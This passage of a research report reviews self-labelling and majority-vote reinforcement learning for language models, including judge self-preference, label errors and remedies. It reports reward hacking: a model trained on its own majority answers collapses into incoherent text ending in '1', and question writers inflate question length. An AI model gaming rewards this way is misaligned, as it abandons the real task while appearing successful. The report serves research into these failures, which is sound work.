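Open-ended work often has no single answer to compare against, so developers use language models as judges. These judges can favour text written by models. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports an experiment in which Meta AI replaced sections of published computer-science papers with AI-written versions. Model judges preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. A judge with a standard grading rubric scored the AI-written section higher every time.

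Meta then designed rubrics that made judges favour the experts' writing, and reported substantial gains from training a model to score well on those rubrics. But the human evidence for those gains was only 38 judgements, 18 of which the researchers made about sections of their own papers.

Such a bias matters because a judge that favours model-written text could approve work that falls short of expert standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

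How much this matters for self-labelling depends on how the filter uses the scores. All the candidates usually come from the same model, so if the judge adds the same bonus to each, their ranking doesn't change. But a filter that accepts everything above a fixed score would let more wrong labels through. Ranking also fails if the judge gives higher scores for a particular habit, such as a confident tone, that is more common in the wrong solutions.

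## Language models trained on their own majority answers

Majority voting needs no answer key or separate checker, so it can label questions that nobody has answered. Reinforcement learning can then reward every solution that ends in the majority answer, as in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) introduced a widely used version, test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the unlabelled questions of the test that will be used to evaluate it.

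### What rewarding agreement does

Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 40% of its attempts, with 15 in 30%, and with various other numbers in the rest, so the label is 12. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the previous model. If each training step is solved exactly, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, the share of 12 rises from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four steps. This improves the model's accuracy on the question if 12 is correct, but if the correct answer is 15, accuracy drops from 30% to about 4%.

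*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, such as its confidence in each word. According to its theory, all these rewards lead to sharpening, so they help only where the model's most probable answers tend to be correct.

*TTRL* nevertheless reports that trained models became more accurate than the majority vote that had supplied their labels, and came close to models trained on the correct answers to the same questions. The calculation for a single question can't explain this, because in it the model only moves towards its initial majority answer. But training on one question also changes the answers to others, and many label errors cancel across questions. The model also votes again at each step, so its labels can improve as it does.

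A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose that of 32 solutions, 6 give the most common wrong answer, 1 gives the correct answer and 25 give other wrong answers. Those 25 get a reward of 0, just as they would with the correct label, so only 7 of the 32 rewards are wrong.

### Early success and then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran this kind of training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At each step, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. They used three training sets and tested the model on competition problems from outside those sets.

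Majority labels led to about the same peak accuracy as correct labels on two training sets, one of 12,000 MATH problems and one of 919 older AIME problems. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy with majority labels rose about as fast as with correct labels until somewhere between steps 400 and 600, when it reached 75% of the final accuracy with correct labels. It then collapsed, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising slowly. Accuracy with majority labels also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes.

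After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every question with incoherent text and the final answer 1. Its reward had jumped just as its accuracy fell, because training rewarded the model for matching its own majority answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

A model that always answers 1 gets the same full reward as one that solves every problem correctly, and a constant answer is much easier to learn than mathematics. The penalty for moving away from the original model should discourage this shortcut, but its weight was only 0.001.

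In this failure, the model stops working on the question at all, whereas with the dropped carries in addition, each model copies a wrong procedure from its predecessor. Filtering by agreement can't detect the problem because the answers all agree.

### Why small sets are safer

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy did not collapse. The model learns nothing more from a problem once all 32 of its solutions agree, and with so few problems it soon reaches this point on nearly all of them. With a large collection, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its solutions disagree. The researchers suspect that continually training it towards agreement eventually favours giving the same answer to every problem. He, Zuo and colleagues also found that training on small sets prevented collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were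 wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid collapse on the full problem set or a large part of it:

- They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with correct answers. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to show when to stop.
- They took all the labels from the untrained model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with similar accuracy. A constant answer of 1 now earns a reward only on problems whose label happens to be 1.
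- They trained on the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes and was comparable to training with correct labels on the whole set.

Early stopping keeps the best model from a run but doesn't improve it. The labelled sample also came from the same collection as the training problems, whereas an easy-to-hard loop has no labelled sample of its hard problems.

The easiest third of the problems is more useful for such a loop because the researchers could also select it by how many of the model's answers agreed, without knowing the correct answers. The average reward on these problems quickly approached 1 and settled at about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from the shortcut. It also had less left to learn, and the researchers warn that longer training might still end in collapse.

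### When the model also writes the questions

A fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore trains one copy of a model to write questions and another to solve them. Let $p$ be the share of the solver's answers that match its majority answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the question writer's reward as

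$$1 - 2\,\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \;-\; \text{a penalty for repeated questions}.$$

The first part is 1 if four of eight answers agree, 0.5 if six agree, and 0 if all eight agree. The questions should therefore get harder as the solver improves, without anyone having to define difficulty.

The trouble is that the solver's vote is least trustworthy on the questions this reward favours. Suppose the solver hesitates between two answers, gives its favourite with probability $c$, and is right about the favourite with the same probability. One training step moves probability towards the favourite by an amount proportional to $c(1-c)$. This raises accuracy if the favourite is right and lowers it equally if it is wrong, so the expected gain is proportional to

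$$c\,(1-c)\,(2c-1).$$

The gain is zero at $c = 50\%$, even though the answers change fastest there, and largest at about 79%. On real questions, the correct answer can often win with less than half the votes because the wrong answers differ from one another. However, a split vote can also mean that the question is ambiguous or faulty, as Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*.

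The question writer can also find shortcuts. When Yu, Liang and colleagues reran R-Zero, a measure of the variety of its questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long. The questions also became harder for the untrained model, which the researchers attribute mostly to their length. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that solvers, question writers and evaluators can adapt to one another while results on independent tests stagnate.

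### Label accuracy in VisPlay

*VisPlay* (He, Huang et al., 2025) applies R-Zero's approach to questions about images. The solver trained only on questions for which between 25% and 75% of its answers agreed. The table gives the paper's estimate of the majority labels' accuracy in each round, judged by another language model, and the solver's accuracy on the same questions at each stage of training.

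| Questions from | Majority labels | Untrained solver | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 72% | 39.0% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |
| Round 2 | 65% | 37.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| Round 3 | 61% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.5% | 45.0% |

Over three rounds, the solver improved on all three sets of questions even though the label error rate rose from 28% to 39%.

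Harder questions explain only part of the decline. From the first set to the third, the untrained solver's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, while label accuracy fell by 11. The advantage of voting also shrank. The solver that labelled the first set was right 39.0% of the time with a single answer, and voting added 33 points. Voting added 22.5 points to the labelling solver's 42.5% on the second set, and 19.5 points to 41.5% on the third. This would be expected if training brings a model's single answers closer to its majority answers, which leaves less for the model to learn from the vote. The generation-verification gap closed in a similar way in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

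Scores on other tests rose less steadily. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 40.4 to 44.5 in the first round, fell to 41.0 in the second and reached 48.6 in the third. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) added a third role, a model that writes code to draw the images. Its 4-billion-parameter solver's average rose from 50.2 to 53.5 in the first round and stayed at about that level in the next two, at 52.8 and 53.4.

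Training the question writer may also account for only a small part of R-Zero's gains. Deng and colleagues compared R-Zero with a simpler loop in which an untrained model wrote the questions. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the average for Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 44.1 to 51.8 with the simple loop and to 52.9 with R-Zero. For the 4-billion-parameter version, it rose from 43.6 to 45.7 with the simple loop and to 45.9 with R-Zero. R-Zero scored slightly higher, but it also had more questions to choose from. Most of the gain therefore came from training on majority answers and did not require a question writer that adapted to the solver.

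### Starting from easy labelled problems

EasyRL is closer to the easy-to-hard loop in this report. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 mathematics problems with existing difficulty ratings. They kept the correct answers to the 2,000 problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 and removed the answers to the 18,000 rated 5.0 to 10.0. The model first trained on the easy problems with their answers, then ran three rounds of self-labelling on the rest.

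In each round, the model attempts every remaining problem twice. If the two answers agree, that answer becomes the label. If they differ, the model reviews both and chooses one, or leaves the problem for a later round if its uncertainty is above a threshold. The correctly labelled easy problems stay in the training mix throughout.

EasyRL's label accuracy over its 18,000 problems rose from round to round. This differs from VisPlay's result partly because EasyRL measured accuracy on the same problems each round, while VisPlay measured it on new questions. On a fixed set of questions, VisPlay's solver also improved, from 39% to 49%.

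The designs also push label accuracy in opposite directions. VisPlay rewards questions on which the model's answers disagree, and its filter discards those on which more than 75% of the answers agree, even though their labels are the most likely to be correct. EasyRL accepts such high-agreement questions first and postpones the uncertain ones until the model has improved. The problems it selected still became harder. For the 7-billion-parameter model, their average difficulty rating was 7.4 in the third round, compared with 6.9 for the whole collection. But the difficulty rose only as fast as the model became confident, and people had written all the problems, so there was no question-writing model that could fill the set with ambiguous ones.

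Removing the selection of labels from the method lowered average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.9 for the larger one. Removing the initial training on labelled problems lowered it by 2.0 and 3.5 points. Using one round of self-labelling instead of three lowered it by 2.2 and 1.6 points.

EasyRL raised the larger model's average on five mathematics tests from 38.5% to 50.6%. Training only on the 2,000 labelled problems raised it to 43.3%, so the unlabelled problems helped. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also report that EasyRL beat training with correct answers to all 20,000 problems, which reached 49.5%. That lead is too small to mean much, since two more correct answers on the 30 AIME problems would account for it.

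### A small amount of human data

R-Few adds human examples to R-Zero's loop. Yu, Liang and colleagues drew 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions with answers (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The question-writing model is given up to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the human and machine-written sets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
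|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. With 5% of the human data, the larger model did slightly better than one trained on all of it, while the smaller model remained well behind. The human examples also kept the questions varied and stopped them from getting longer.

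The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the 1% or 5%, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over R-Zero came directly from the human answers. The questions were more stable, which suggests that the examples also improved the loop itself. Other outside information can help too. SPICE, a related system that takes its answers from source documents, scored 51.4 and 55.4 on the same tests.

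### Which models and subjects fail

Mathematics with Qwen models is a favourable case for this method. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on majority answers to 1,024 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Only the models specialised in mathematics made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding confidence instead of agreement led to collapse in every setting.

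Some of these models had tolerated answer keys in which 30% or more of the answers were wrong. Majority labels, unlike a fixed key with errors, change to match the model's answers, so the model can take the shortcut of always giving the same answer. Fixed labels also had a stabilising effect in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues.

A model's earlier training can affect how much it gains from majority labels. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing from them. The base Llama model did gain from them when it had first been trained on worked reasoning, and it gained more when it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

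He, Zuo and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward based on the model's own outputs. The timing of the fall depended mainly on the model's initial abilities, and much less on the details of the method. The number of steps before a model collapses predicts how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers, so they propose using it as a test. In preliminary experiments, they also had models check their own answers on problems where checking is easier than solving, and these runs kept improving without collapse.

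*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when majority labels are reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the majority is small, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round.

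### More reliable answers or new ones

A model may score higher after this training because it has learned to put its answer in the required form, to give its usual answer more reliably, or to solve problems on which its usual answer was wrong. A loop that moves to harder problems needs the third kind of improvement, because giving the usual answer more reliably lowers accuracy on problems where that answer is wrong.

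Some of the largest gains come from models learning to answer in the expected format. Before training with VisPlay, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 32.8% on a test of yes-or-no questions, well below chance, so many of its answers were probably unusable. After one round of training, it scored 91.8%. EasyRL's smallest model rose from 1.5% to 19.4% on science questions with four options each, which is still below chance.

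Deng and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their loop, the model's single answers become about as accurate as its initial majority vote, even on the questions where it is least certain. The proof assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes, so it doesn't guarantee fewer errors than the first vote made. It also leaves out much of what happens in real training, where learning from one question can correct the majority answer to another.

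Real runs show both kinds of gain, but mostly the gain in reliability. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, training on majority labels improved single answers almost as much as training on correct labels did, but improved the majority vote only about a quarter as much. Shafayat and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on the test questions themselves. A vote after training was only slightly more accurate than a vote among 32 answers from the untrained model.

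## Wrong answers that a model gives consistently

The hardest wrong answers for a vote to catch are self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time it is asked.

### Measuring self-consistent errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines these errors measurably. A model gives its most probable answer to a question and then 15 more answers with some randomness. If the first answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent when the other 15 all mean the same thing as the first, and inconsistent when any of them differs.

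They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 400 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each, that share rises from 20% to 50%. The questions in both tests are mostly factual and the models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for reasoning problems or for today's much stronger models.

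The table shows how well several detectors spotted wrong answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to science questions. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
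| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on trivia, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on science | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on science, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The failure in the first row follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary. A probe is a small network that reads a model's internal activity and learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined the two probes' scores. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped.

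Probes need known answers to train on, and a self-labelling loop has those only for easy problems. Probes in a loop would therefore be used on harder problems than those they were trained on, so the probes that Tan and colleagues trained on one subject and tested on the other are the better guide to how well they would work.

The reasoning behind an answer may also help show whether the answer is wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, found that the intermediate steps of wrong solutions waver more between possible final answers than those of correct solutions. But they looked only at questions to which the model gave more than one answer, which excludes self-consistent errors.

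### What a unanimity filter leaves behind

Suppose a model labels 1,000 problems. It gets 700 right, 200 wrong in scattered ways and 100 consistently wrong. A filter then samples several more answers to each problem from the model and keeps a label only if they all match it. The filter removes 100 of the right labels, because the model's answers vary on some problems it usually gets right, and keeps the other 600. It also keeps 2 of the scattered errors and all 100 consistent ones. The label error rate falls from 30% to 14.5%, but 98% of the remaining wrong labels are consistent errors.

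Running the filter again can remove the last 2 scattered errors, lowering the error rate to 14.3%. If the second pass also drops some right labels, the error rate will be higher than that. In the purity formula, the filter accepts 86% of right labels and 100% of consistent errors, so the ratio of right labels to consistent errors falls from 7 to 6.

The same filter is much less effective on harder problems. If the model answers 300 problems correctly, gives scattered wrong answers to 400 and gives a consistent wrong answer to each of the other 300, the filter might keep 200 of the correct answers, 4 of the scattered wrong ones and all 300 of the consistent wrong ones. About 60% of the labels it keeps are then wrong.

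Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found error rates nearly this high in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Students in a graduate course collected 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The corresponding error rate was 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it wrote out its reasoning. Some of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

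Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding reordered them on 48 questions, the mini model's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Its majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. Reordering the options, like swapping the two numbers in a sum, is therefore an easy way to expose some false agreement, but it doesn't catch misconceptions unrelated to the order.

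Written reasoning reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on competition mathematics, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from an average of 37% to 14%. A model that reasons when labeling its own training data therefore produces far fewer wrong labels, but voting is less effective at removing those that remain.

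Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't solve this. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

A model's consistency on a subject is also not a good guide to which of its labels to trust. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a 2026 study of medical concepts, found that among models with equal medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more prone to known mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

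### Semantic drift in word lists and NELL

Language researchers found a related problem, which they call semantic drift, when they built word lists by self-labelling. A program might start with a few women's names, find phrases that contain them, and use those phrases to find more names. If the list includes Rose and Iris, the program can treat "a bouquet of" as a typical phrase. It then adds tulips and daffodils, which lead to more phrases about flowers. Each new word fits the ones already on the list, so the list can look coherent even after its meaning has changed.

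A well-known example is the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. NELL read web pages continuously and sorted what it found into a few hundred categories and relations, such as cities, companies and sports teams. In each round it added the facts it scored as most reliable and retrained on them. After it classed internet cookies as baked goods, it labeled computer files as baked goods too, because web pages mention deleting both.

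After 67 days, NELL had collected about 242,000 facts, of which an estimated 74% were correct. Precision fell from about 90% for facts added in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Some of this decline probably happened because NELL found the easiest facts first, not because of drift.

NELL guarded against drift by learning many categories together, with rules such as that nothing can be both a city and a person, and by combining evidence from several extraction methods. The rules could not block a misreading that broke none of them. After about six months, the researchers began spending a few minutes on each category every two weeks to correct obvious mistakes.

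### False majorities and checks with tools

Under majority voting, a wrong answer can become the label without being unanimous. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports results for votes among 16 answers from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The vote was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 problems, 51% of problems from the AMC school competition and 81% of problems from the harder AIME. Wrong votes are therefore most common on the hardest problems, which an easy-to-hard loop reaches last.

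Training then makes the majorities for wrong answers larger. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, once with majority labels and once with the correct answers. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with majority labels, but accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its limit. Final accuracy was 22% with majority labels and 63% with the correct answers. Confidence-weighted votes and a penalty for uniform answers raised accuracy with majority labels to only 23.5%.

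The tool-verification method adds evidence from outside the vote. For each solution, a second model writes a short Python program that tries to calculate the answer from the question. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. Suppose 20 solutions give the wrong answer, 12, and 10 give the right answer, 15. If the programs match 2 of the wrong solutions and 6 of the right ones, the right answer wins by 34 votes to 28.

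The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME problems after training. It separates the effect of running code from the effect of using a second model.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 15.8% |
| Vote with programs that the model writes itself | 16.7% |
| Vote with a second model's verdicts, without running code | 18.3% |
| Vote with a second model's programs | 20.8% |

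The second model could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems by itself, so it wasn't just supplying better answers. The test has only 30 problems, and the gain is about one and a half problems. But tool verification beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, and two other models kept most of the gain when they wrote their own programs.

The method needs a reasonably capable checker. A model with 0.5 billion parameters often wrote programs that printed the proposed answer without calculating anything, and training with its verdicts gave worse results than training with a plain vote. Even the usual second model correctly judged only about 73% of solutions. Giving unconfirmed solutions no vote was less reliable than giving them one vote.

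Tool checks also changed the fewest labels where false majorities were most common, with only 5% changed on AIME compared with 13% on MATH-500. Correct solutions to AIME problems are probably too rare to win even with extra votes, and the method can only choose an answer that at least one solution gave.

The tool can help much more when its output determines the answer. In one test, the model had to work out which of two people always tells the truth and which always lies, and the second model translated its solutions into input for a logic solver. Training on the majority answer alone lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%.

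### How often different models share a wrong answer

A vote across different models removes one model's consistent error only if the others don't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

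*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

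The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice tests to forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

Models may share an error because one wrong option is unusually plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for this with 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer to a question. On a scale where 0 is this expected level and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing scored about 0.17 and those with the least similar about 0.09. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors, although the study didn't test whether this makes a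 vote more accurate. The correction matters less to a self-labelling loop, because a vote accepts a shared wrong answer whatever its cause.

Tan and colleagues seem to find the opposite, but they count different questions. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Those questions include ones that Llama gets right, while Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models get wrong.

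The two results can both be true. Suppose the second model correctly answers 70% of the questions on which the first is consistently wrong. On the other 30%, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and half of those errors are consistent. The overlap is then 9%. If the second model correctly answers 10% of these questions and the other rates stay the same, the overlap is 27%.

In the earlier example, the filter kept 600 right labels and 100 consistent errors, an error rate of about 14%. If a second model agrees with 540 of the right labels and repeats 18 of the errors, requiring its agreement lowers the error rate to about 3%. On problems that are hard for both models, it might agree with only 300 of the right labels and repeat 54 of the errors, which leaves the error rate at about 15%. A second model is therefore likely to help less as the loop reaches problems that neither model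 can solve.

### Separate mistakes or a common fault

A model's consistent errors could be separate mistakes on individual problems or the result of one fault that affects many problems. Separate mistakes are less dangerous because the model can memorise them as exceptions, while a shared fault recurs at every level of difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that most errors on varied questions are separate. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the errors in majority labels pushed the model in almost unrelated directions. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to estimate how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent answers with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers for five open models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93%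 on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME.

These results mean that most false majorities come from a stable preference for one wrong answer to a particular question, so collecting more samples only makes that answer more certain to win the vote. The researchers acknowledge that these preferences could still have a common cause. For example, a model that fails to carry digits when adding also has a stable preference for one wrong answer to each affected sum. The simulation would reproduce its errors perfectly, but researchers couldn't tell from it that one faulty rule caused them all.

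Some faults affect many of a model's answers in the same way. NELL's misreading of cookies spread to other words, and KataGo misjudged a whole family of ring positions. In Ding's tests, both GPT-4.1 models chose option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, compared with 25% for an even spread.

The balance probably depends on the task. Easy-to-hard loops often use problems such as sums, in which the same rule has to work at every level. For these problems, it is safer to assume that the errors share a fault until someone has checked a sample of them.

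### What each remedy adds

More samples, confidence weights and penalties for uniform answers all rely on the model's existing predictions. They can remove scattered errors, but they do little to correct errors the model makes with high confidence.

A model trained differently adds other knowledge, but its greater ability may matter more than the difference in training. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a weaker model from another company did no better than Claude alone. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how well a second model finds mistakes that the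 first made on its own.

Running code provides a calculated result, which is useful if the program correctly represents the question. An error in translating the question into code can make the calculation confirm a wrong answer.

An exact verifier would remove all 300 wrong labels in the first example, but the 100 problems with consistent errors would then drop out of the training data. A second model or a better improvement step might close that gap in coverage.

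Unlike agreement, human spot checks can measure the label error rate. A reviewer who checked 100 labels drawn at random from the 702 that the filter kept would find about 14 or 15 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 7 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, each check corrects only one label, and the reviewer would have to check all 702 to find every error. If the errors share a cause, a few examples may be enough to identify it. The developers can then filter out every affected label, as Shin and colleagues did with overflowing blocks, or add correct examples to the seed data.

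Spot checks on easy problems are not enough, because a fault such as the dropped carry may appear only at the next level of difficulty. The checks have to include the newest and hardest labels, which are also the hardest for people to judge.
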